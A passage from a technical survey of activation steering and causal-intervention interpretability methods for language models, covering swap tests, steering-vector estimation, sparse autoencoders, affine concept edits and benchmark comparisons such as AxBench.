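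They then trained a small network to say whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the search found a rotation under which every swap gave the right output. Looking for the same variables in groups of individual neurons gave the right output for at most 73% of swaps, where chance is 50%. By the third layer, even the rotation did little better than chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same examples that trained the rotation, so they may partly reflect overfitting.

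*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every intervention has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. Even then, the network may not have the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, an early language model, which had been further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" for "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other got a perfect score. But a second rotation split its block into a part for each word, with accuracies of up to 98%, so the block seems to have stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the small network failed to split its equality variables, so those are better candidates for real factors.

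### A map that can fit any algorithm

The definition of the swap test doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with a general invertible map, which splits the activation into one block for each variable and a leftover block that doesn't affect behaviour. Esser and colleagues used almost the same layout for their flow. If some concepts lie on curves, a nonlinear map seems like the natural choice.

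Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes meaningless. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map gives a perfect score. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
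- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation makes the later layers produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random weights almost always meet the condition about different inputs.

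The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. Different inputs give different activations, so each activation that occurs in normal use identifies its input. Because a single real number can carry unlimited information, the map can assign codes in which every coordinate, on its own, identifies the input. One can then work out the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input from the variable's coordinate.

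A swap combines coordinates from two inputs into a code that no single input produces. The map's inverse can send this code to any unused activation. For each swapped code, we work out the algorithm's answer after the swap and choose an unused activation from which the later layers give that answer. One is always available, because the swapped codes can be listed one by one, while the suitable activations are too numerous to list. The map therefore stays invertible, and every swap gives the right answer. This can happen even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm's variables in any useful sense, because we used the algorithm's answers to build the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

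The map in the proof need not be continuous, so it may not be one that anyone would train, whereas the flows that people use for editing are smooth. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network as the curved map. It is built from steps much like the shifts in a coupling layer. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the rotation's accuracy dropped in the third layer, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. The curved map's accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, and it still exceeded 80% in a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

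They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Of the models they tried, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. The curved map nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random.

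The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly from the start, so its score mostly reflected the power of the map. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's ability and approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

The curved map did not fit every algorithm. One that copies the first object and does all the comparisons at the end stayed at about 50% in the small network. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because the activations did seem to contain the object's identity.

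With a nonlinear encoding, a successful swap may reflect the encoding more than the network. How serious this is depends on how the encoding was trained. Esser and colleagues trained their flow on image pairs and a Gaussian target, without using the classifier's response to edits, so its success in changing the predicted digit can't come from fitting that response. A map trained directly on the outcomes of swaps could succeed by fitting those outcomes.

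### Limiting the map, or testing it elsewhere

Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, avoids the theorem but assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, which may be part of what we wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit between rotations and unlimited maps. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a concept that the network never uses. They proposed penalizing complex probes and using control tasks to measure memorization, but didn't settle the question.

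Another reply is to test the map on different data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But the held-out examples in their main experiments didn't expose the problem, so the new data have to differ from the training data in a relevant way.

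I find this the more promising reply, because it doesn't require deciding the representation's shape in advance. A random network is also a useful control. Geiger and colleagues tested their rotations on random networks, and the scores were at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. If a map does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is no evidence about what training produced. By this standard, the eight-layer map on Pythia provides no evidence, while the linear map provides some.

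### Many steering vectors for one behaviour

Restricting ourselves to fixed directions doesn't make the answer unique either, according to Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their argument uses the fact that some changes to an activation have no effect on the output. Let o(h) be the model's scores for every possible next token. For a small push of strength α,

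o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each entry of h. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true for v plus any multiple of v₀. Infinitely many steering vectors would then produce the same behaviour, and watching the behaviour couldn't tell us which of them represents the concept.

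This is correct if such a v₀ exists, but it may not. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, typically far more rows than h has entries, so its shape doesn't guarantee that any direction has zero effect. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would need to have zero effect for every prompt. A more realistic claim is that many directions have little effect.

To support it, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how many dimensions the activations occupy. They report only 57 to 63 substantial dimensions out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5 3B. This is weak evidence because they used 200 prompts, and if each contributed one activation, the count couldn't have exceeded 199 for any model. A direction in which activations rarely vary may also still affect the output when someone pushes activations along it.

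In their main experiment, they steered these two models in a middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. The steering vector for each trait was the average difference between activations for 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and used classifiers to compare the resulting texts. The texts differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treated as negligible. But the random vectors had length 1. If the steering vector is much longer, as a raw difference between activations can be, adding a random vector hardly changes it, so we would expect similar behaviour.

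Another test added random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and compared the token scores directly. The random vectors changed Qwen's scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54% to 84% as much. These directions clearly affect the models' token scores.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize instead that the change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry predicts this even if all directions matter equally, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. Adding a random vector would then have about 0.71 times the effect of a replacement. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73, but Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which suggests that Llama is less sensitive to some directions than to others.

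They also compared the usual steering vectors with vectors that follow the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in substantially different directions (cosine −0.54), yet the texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that different vectors have the same effect, or that neither vector changed the sentiment much. The equivalence failed under some conditions. For truthfulness and agreeableness, one comparison on familiar prompts gave differences of about 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

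They acknowledge that they tested only two models, in middle layers, on five traits, and that their proof covers only the linear approximation. They also didn't verify that the directions in which activations barely vary are the ones that don't affect the output, or test whether extra constraints, such as the sparsity that Joshi and colleagues impose, would single out one vector. They object to treating a vector that makes text more formal as the model's own representation of formality, but they don't dispute that steering works.

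## How are steering directions found in a language model?

Adding a vector to an activation is easy, so most of the work in steering is finding the vector. Researchers find one by averaging activations over examples, training a classifier, training the vector itself, training a dictionary of directions, or taking a vector already in the model's weights. These methods need different data, and any of them can produce a vector that represents something besides the intended concept.

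### Difference of means

The most common method compares texts that show a concept with texts that don't. The researcher runs the model on both groups, records the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over D⁺) − (mean of h over D⁻).

D⁺ is the set of texts that express the concept, and D⁻ is the set they are contrasted with. *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on a software framework for steering, allows D⁻ to contain either texts expressing the opposite concept or unrelated texts. For example, if D⁺ contains happy texts, using sad texts as D⁻ gives a vector from sad to happy, while using neutral texts gives a vector from neutral to happy.

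Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used this method to make models explain things by analogy. Xu took 1,000 topics, such as how bar codes work, from Reddit questions and put each into three prompts that asked for a literal explanation ("Explain [concept] technically") and three that asked for an analogy. Xu used 600 topics for training, 100 for choosing the layer and 300 for testing. The activations came from the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma 2 9B raised the quality of its analogies from 2.74 to 3.53 on a five-point scale, as judged by another model, but simply asking for an analogy did better.

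The same steps can turn a description of a character trait into a vector. Researchers rewrite the description as an instruction, such as "be flattering", and contrast prompts that contain it with prompts that don't. These vectors are often called persona vectors, after a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues.

Methods vary widely in how many examples they use to find a direction. According to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an early method called activation addition used a single pair of texts, for example to get a "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Its successor, contrastive activation addition, averages the differences over hundreds of pairs. Many of these pairs are a multiple-choice question written twice, once with each answer, so that subtracting one from the other cancels everything except the answer. Braun found that a vector steers more reliably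 when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions.

When there are no matched counterexamples, a common substitute is the average over the whole dataset. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this method, which subtracts that average from the average over examples that show the concept. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the concept, the result is (1 − p) times the ordinary difference of means, so it has the same direction and any contamination in the ordinary vector remains.

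### The weights of a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a label from an activation h by computing r·h plus a constant, where r is a vector of learned weights. It needs the same labelled examples as a difference of means, and r could also be added to h to steer the model. But training optimizes r to predict the label, so adding r to h can steer the model poorly even when the probe is accurate.

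Suppose the two directions used earlier, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), have strengths a and b that vary independently. The difference of means for a is u. The ideal probe for a is r = (1, −0.75), because r·u = 1 and r·w = 0, so b doesn't affect the reading. But r equals about 1.56u − 0.94w, so adding it as an edit raises a by about 1.56 and also lowers b by about 0.94.

The forum comment *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* instead recommends steering with a vector at right angles to every other feature's direction, which is r in this example. Steering along r is the cleaner edit if later layers read b by taking the dot product with w, and steering along u is cleaner if they recover b exactly. Neither method measures how later layers read b.

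A probe's accuracy is weak evidence that it has found the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often classify well while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside the concept.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

One can also treat v as a set of adjustable numbers and train it. The data are prompts x with desired continuations y. The model's weights stay fixed, and training minimizes

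−Σ log P(y | x, with v added to the activation).

Finding a steering direction doesn't require negative examples. Braun describes 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues, who started from random vectors and trained them until the language model GPT-2 reproduced chosen sentences almost perfectly.

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes produces a steering vector too. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that were fine-tuned on a narrow task and also changed their behaviour in related areas. In many cases, the fine-tuning essentially added one constant vector. Training such a vector directly produced the same kind of generalization.

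A more flexible version, representation fine-tuning, learns the edit

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R picks out a few coordinates of the activation. The edit replaces their current values, Rh, with new ones, Wh + b, which depend on the input.

The drawback of training is that it can produce a vector that elicits the desired text even if the model doesn't use that direction for the concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, so it would be hard to say which concept the vector represents.

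### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

All these methods start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions without labels. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers, called latents:

z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

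ĥ = b_d + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training runs over activations from a large body of text and, in the standard version, minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards sparsity, which means that most latents are zero for any given input. (The directions have a fixed length, since training could otherwise shrink the latents and lengthen the directions to compensate.)

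The dictionary needs a sparsity term because it has more directions than dimensions, so the same activation has many exact descriptions. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, for a total of 1.4. It is also 1 of the third, for a total of 1, so training pushes toward the description with one active latent. Researchers hope that a model's concepts are also rarely active, so that the sparsest descriptions use those concepts. How well this works depends on choices such as λ and the size of the dictionary. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on interpretability research, discusses the complaint that training these dictionaries is more art than science.

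A researcher steers by finding a latent whose most strongly activating passages share the desired concept, then using its decoder direction as v. These passages show what activates the latent, but steering depends on how its direction affects later layers. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a latent's downstream connections help predict whether it will steer the model.

### Output vectors of single neurons

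The MLP in each layer consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron n computes a number a_n from the current activation, then adds a_n·w_n to the residual stream, where w_n is a fixed column of the model's weights. So w_n is a steering vector that the model already has, and its strength a_n depends on the context. To steer with the neuron, one adds a multiple of w_n regardless of a_n.

In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a way to choose neurons for steering without labelled examples or training, described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and readouts from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens gives a vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, describes it as a way to find internal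 representations that a model can readily put into words. An AI agent or a simple similarity search made the final choice. The neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

Many researchers had given up on neurons because they often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The sign of the activation also matters. The "John" neuron promotes the word only when its activation is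 negative, so the vector for steering is −w_n.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

A neuron's effect under an unusually strong push is weaker evidence of its normal role. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from Neuron Persona Library, reports the results of pushing each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asking it "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. But the pushes were up to 1.25 times the size of a typical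 activation, and the test used only that one question.

### What else gets into the vector

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. Let A be 1 if an explanation uses an analogy and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be 1 if its tone is informal. Suppose that

h = A·u + B·w + noise,

where the noise has the same average in both groups. Leaving out that average, which will cancel, the two means are

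E[h | A = 1] = u + P(B = 1 | A = 1)·w,
E[h | A = 0] = P(B = 1 | A = 0)·w.

Subtracting gives

v = u + [P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0)]·w.

If 80% of the explanations with analogies are informal, but only 30% of the others are, then the steering direction is v = u + 0.5w, where u adds an analogy and w changes the tone from formal to informal. Adding v therefore introduces an analogy and also shifts the tone halfway towards informal. Collecting more examples with the same imbalance won't remove the tone shift, because it only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise. The beard direction that also changed a face's gender had the same problem.

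In the worst case, the two probabilities are close to 1 and 0, and v contains all of w. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes such a case, in which models had to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The contrast was between a model's successes and its failures, which might give a vector for better reasoning. On contradictory pairs, success nearly always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment". The vector therefore mostly pushed the model towards "contradiction". Using the main direction of variation among the differences, instead of their average, didn't help, since accuracy on the entailment items fell to 44.2%.

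Balancing the data solves the problem for any labelled confounder. If informal texts are equally common in both groups, the bracket is zero and v = u. One can also compute the difference separately among formal and informal texts and average the two results. Xu's prompts balanced the topic automatically, because every topic appeared in both groups.

A cheaper remedy is to estimate w and project it out of the vector:

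v′ = v − (v·w/‖w‖²)·w.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested how an uneven mix of topics affects steering vectors, using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. It compared a balanced dataset with a skewed one in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A vector made by subtracting the overall mean scored 0.565 on the balanced data and 0.306 on the skewed data, where it pointed close to the topic direction (cosine 0.849). Projecting out the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which removes variation that the concepts share and needs no topic labels, scored 0.543 and produced a vector with a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction.

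However, projection can overcorrect. With u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the contaminated vector u + 0.5w is (1.3, 0.4). Projecting out w gives (0.64, −0.48), which equals u − 0.6w. The original vector raised informality by 0.5, but the projected vector lowers it by 0.6. Projection recovers u only if the two directions are at right angles. If later layers compute informality as the dot product with w, the projected vector doesn't change informality, as in the comparison with probes. The AxBench scores alone can't rule out such an overcorrection.

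Xu used projection to remove the part of the analogy vector that promoted the token "Imagine", after steering with the vector at high strength made the model's output collapse. This shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. The token can't have been the only cause of the collapse, because the cleaned vector still made Gemma's output collapse at 1.5 times its original length.

Supervised training helps if it accounts for the confounder. A vector trained to reproduce explanations by analogy, 80% of which are informal, will encode informality along with analogy, since both make the target text more likely. Training has to include formal examples or penalize changes in tone. SAE-targeted steering, another method that Braun describes, includes such a penalty. It first trains a predictor of how any steering vector will change the latents of a sparse autoencoder, then constructs a vector that raises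 the wanted latent while changing the others as little as possible.

Even without an outside confounder, the behaviour may combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B with a difference of means from a set of biomedical questions and found that the concepts in the model's responses were scattered over many subjects. Steering with separate basis vectors gave much tighter groups of concepts, such as cell signalling, treatment and disease. Some of this tighter grouping may come from the method's filtering step, which the paper acknowledges could make the surviving vectors more consistent.

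### Which tokens and layers to use

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much the choice of tokens matters. They built vectors for 20 targets, including mentioning dogs, writing with many emoji and refusing requests, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They took activations from the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, or the answer alone, and in each case used either the last token or the average over all tokens. The table gives the average success rate, counting an answer as a success if it shows the target behaviour and is still readable.

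| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Answers full of emoji are a poor source for an emoji steering vector. The activation at the end of a prompt that asks for emoji works better, and Ye and colleagues think this is because it reflects what the model is about to do.

The researchers tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. After "big", the model has to compute "small", but it no longer has to once the text includes "small". Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. In another test, they took the vectors made from prompts with answers and projected out the direction found just before the behaviour begins, which reduced success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

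The activation before an answer also reflects the question and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues subtract out their effect. For example, they run the model on instructions and examples about dogs, followed by a final question and the unfinished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then run it on the final question and sentence alone, and take the difference between the two last-token activations. Averaging such differences raised success in Gemma 2 9B to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast with negative examples. This fits the confounding formula, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share.

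These scores are the best over a range of layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. A check on held-out questions confirmed that using the last token of a prompt works better than averaging over an answer, although persona-vector methods usually average over tokens. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about source texts for a small set of traits.

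Most researchers choose the layer by trial and error. Xu tried every layer and found that the best ones are near the point where the analogy vector stops changing direction from one layer to the next. Braun reports that the best layers for contrastive activation addition are typically in the middle of the network.

Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, found something similar when removing concepts. A concept can be removed at the layer where texts with and without it are easiest to tell apart, or slightly later, once its direction has settled. Later removal suppressed the concept more in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. For negation in GPT-2 XL, removal at the earlier layer left 59% of the original separation, while removal one layer later left 31%. In Gemma models, however, the later layer worked better only 44.1% of the time.

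Where a vector is added within a layer can also matter. A vector added just before the MLP passes through the MLP's nonlinear steps, which may weaken it. The blog post *pre MLP steering* describes experiments in which a Gemma model hardly responded to such a vector but became steerable when the vector was added after the MLP.

### Adding, clamping and projecting out

Adding a steering vector pushes every input by the same amount, including text that already shows the concept strongly.

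Clamping sets the concept's strength to a chosen value c. It needs a reading r as well as a direction v, scaled so that r·v = 1:

h′ = h + (c − r·h)·v.

If the strength is already c, nothing changes. With a sparse autoencoder, clamping means replacing one latent with c and decoding.

Projecting out removes the component of the activation along v. If v has length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v)·v.

Subtracting an activation's component along v clamps that component to zero, with v used both to measure the component and to edit it. Subtracting twice the component reflects the activation, which flips the component's sign.

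An edit whose strength is linear in the activation can be built into the weights. If a layer writes Mx to the residual stream, replacing M with (I − vvᵀ)M removes the component of its output along the unit vector v, without adding any computation when the model runs. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identified a similar edit in a widely discussed demonstration, in which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by rewriting some of its weights. They showed that the new weights push activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. Astra had built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, to stop the small model from repeating itself. The synthetic texts worked substantially better for this than samples of the small model's own output.

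### Affine edits that disturb the activation as little as possible

Adding, clamping and projecting out are all affine edits, meaning that they have the form h′ = Ah + b. One can therefore ask which affine edit removes a concept with the least change to everything else. An existing method called LEACE answers this for a precise version of the question. It requires the edited activation to have zero covariance with the concept's label, so that a linear predictor can learn nothing about the label. Among the edits that achieve this, it picks the one with the smallest average squared change in h. For a single yes-or-no concept, the solution simplifies to

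h′ = h − [r·(h − μ)/(r·δ)]·δ, with r = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference of means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Apart from its scale, the vector r is the weight vector of a standard linear probe. The edit therefore uses a probe to measure the concept and the difference of means to change it.

In the two-dimensional example, let a and b be independent coin tosses. The state with a = b = 1 is (1.6, 0.8). Projecting out u removes 1.6 and leaves (0, 0.8), although 0.6 of what it removed came from b. LEACE gives (1.1, 0.8), which sets a to its average of 0.5 and leaves b at 1. When the factors are correlated, LEACE also has to change b, because b then carries information about a.

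Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that ordinary projection is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. They then extended the method from removing a concept to replacing it. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activation with the label of the old concept, and c₂ its covariance with the label of the new one. For one pair of concepts, their edit comes to

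h′ = h + m·(c₂ − c₁), where m = r·(h − μ)/(r·c₁) and r = Σ⁻¹c₁.

The number m measures how much of the old concept the activation contains, compared with the average. The edit subtracts that amount along the old direction and adds it along the new one. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the label covariances from samples of 1,000 and Σ from 50,000.

A reflection can also turn horses into motorcycles, but it turns motorcycles into horses too. In the image generator SDXL, reflection lowered the motorcycle score on prompts that asked for motorcycles from 70.7 to 52.9. With MidSteer the score stayed at 70.7, and the two methods replaced horses about equally well. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to replace toxicity with helpfulness. At strength 5, toxicity fell from 0.371 to 0.281 and the score for unrelated concepts stayed at about 8.5 out of 10. With ordinary steering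 at the same strength, toxicity was 0.380 and the score for unrelated concepts fell to 3.11. The proof of minimal disturbance applies at strength 1, so it doesn't cover this result. The proof also measures disturbance as distance between activations, and a small change in activations can still change the text a great deal.

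## How well does adding a direction change what a language model does?

Researchers compare steering methods mainly by how strongly they bring out a chosen concept, averaged over many concepts. They also measure how much the effect of a single vector varies across inputs. A method can do well on average and still fail, or even have the opposite effect, on many inputs.

### The AxBench ranking

Most recent comparisons use *AxBench* (2025), which tests the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with 500 concepts for each layer tested. The concepts come from a public list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, so many are narrow, such as "terms related to apple trees". For each concept, methods that learn from examples get 72 responses that express it and 72 that don't.

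In a test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction and also work the concept into its answer. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent and relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 1.5. If it leaves the concept out, it scores 0, and so does gibberish that repeats the concept.

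In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reprint the benchmark's original scores for the 9B model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Representation fine-tuning | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. Prompting's two scores differ slightly because each layer has its own list of concepts. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, trains one direction per concept to both detect the concept and steer towards it.

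Every nonzero score is at least 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at most 19% of the answers steered with a sparse autoencoder managed all three things even partly, compared with at least 54% of the answers produced by prompting.

Representation fine-tuning also edits activations and comes second, so editing activations isn't in itself the problem. But its edit depends on the current activation, unlike adding a difference of means. Prompting also has an advantage on this test because the models were trained to follow instructions. The choice of concepts, however, should have favoured sparse autoencoders, since every concept on the list started as a description of a latent.

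### Choosing latents by what they do

The result may be poor because the descriptions were based on the text that activates each latent. Arad and colleagues argue that many latents detect something in the input but have little influence on the output. They measure the two roles separately with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to find the tokens it promotes. A latent gets a high input score if the tokens that activate it are also the ones its decoder direction promotes. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how far those tokens rise in the model's predictions.

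Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the late ones. For example, a latent in layer 8 of one model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

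When Arad and colleagues kept only the latents with an output score of at least 0.1, they got benchmark scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the original scores. But they also got 0.293 and 0.387 when they reran the benchmark without the filter, so the filter accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement at layer 31. The rest could come from a different sample of instructions or from an inconsistent judge.

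The filter also drops concepts whose latents have low output scores, while the other methods' averages cover the whole list, so the comparison with LoRA is too favourable to the filtered latents. *From Input to Output* (2026) allows for this by measuring how the score changes as a filter keeps more or fewer of the 500 concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, a filter based on descriptions of both a latent's inputs and its effects did 30.5% better than the output-score filter, but only 23.2% better than no filter. The output-score filter must therefore have done about 6% worse than no filter on that model.

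Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents active mostly in posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, Gemma 2 9B then scored about as well as *AxBench* had reported for LoRA.

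This isn't a like-for-like comparison. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, probably because a tag is simpler than a description of a latent, and choosing the 50 best matches selects topics for which a good latent exists. Prompting still beat the latents overall, but on the concept score alone the latents nearly matched it, which they had not come close to doing with the original descriptions. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so poor descriptions seem to explain a good deal of the original result.

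### Better training objectives, and the ranking in late 2026

A vector can also improve through better training. The usual objective makes a response that contains the concept more likely. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train the vector to make the model prefer that response to an ordinary one. Let y_c be the response with the concept, y the ordinary response and |y| its length in tokens. With the vector added, training raises

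Δ = β·log P(y_c | x)/|y_c| − log P(y | x)/|y|.

The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model assigns y_c a much lower probability than y. An earlier preference method penalized the steered model for moving far from the original. Wu and colleagues dropped that penalty because steering is often meant to produce text the original model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

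A second term trains the same vector for suppression by removing the activation's positive component along the vector and rewarding the model for preferring y. Training also varies the steering strength at random so that the vector works at more than one strength.

On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this objective beat the usual one and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting, though prompting still worked better. However, the trained edits kept suppressing a concept even when user prompts were written to override the model's instructions, while an instruction not to mention the concept often failed.

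By late 2026, some activation methods had outscored prompting on existing benchmarks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models, including prompting, fine-tuning and newer approaches such as FLAS, which moves activations along a learned flow. It separately scored how strongly each method expressed the target concept and how much it degraded everything else. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without doing more damage. Methods with trained edits generally offered a better trade-off than those that only average activations.

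The best choice therefore depends on how much damage is acceptable. One trained method, which adjusts its strength at each token and acts on every layer, raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, while the other scores fell by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale. A user can also turn steering up or down continuously, which is hard to do with a prompt. These rankings come almost entirely from small Gemma models, though, and may not hold for models that follow instructions much better.

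### Inputs on which steering backfires

Steering can work well on average even when its effect varies widely between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation on a large scale. They tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions covering personality traits, truthfulness, sycophancy and risks from AI.

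For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this with the vector multiplied by each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability. It is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it pushes the model away from the trait.

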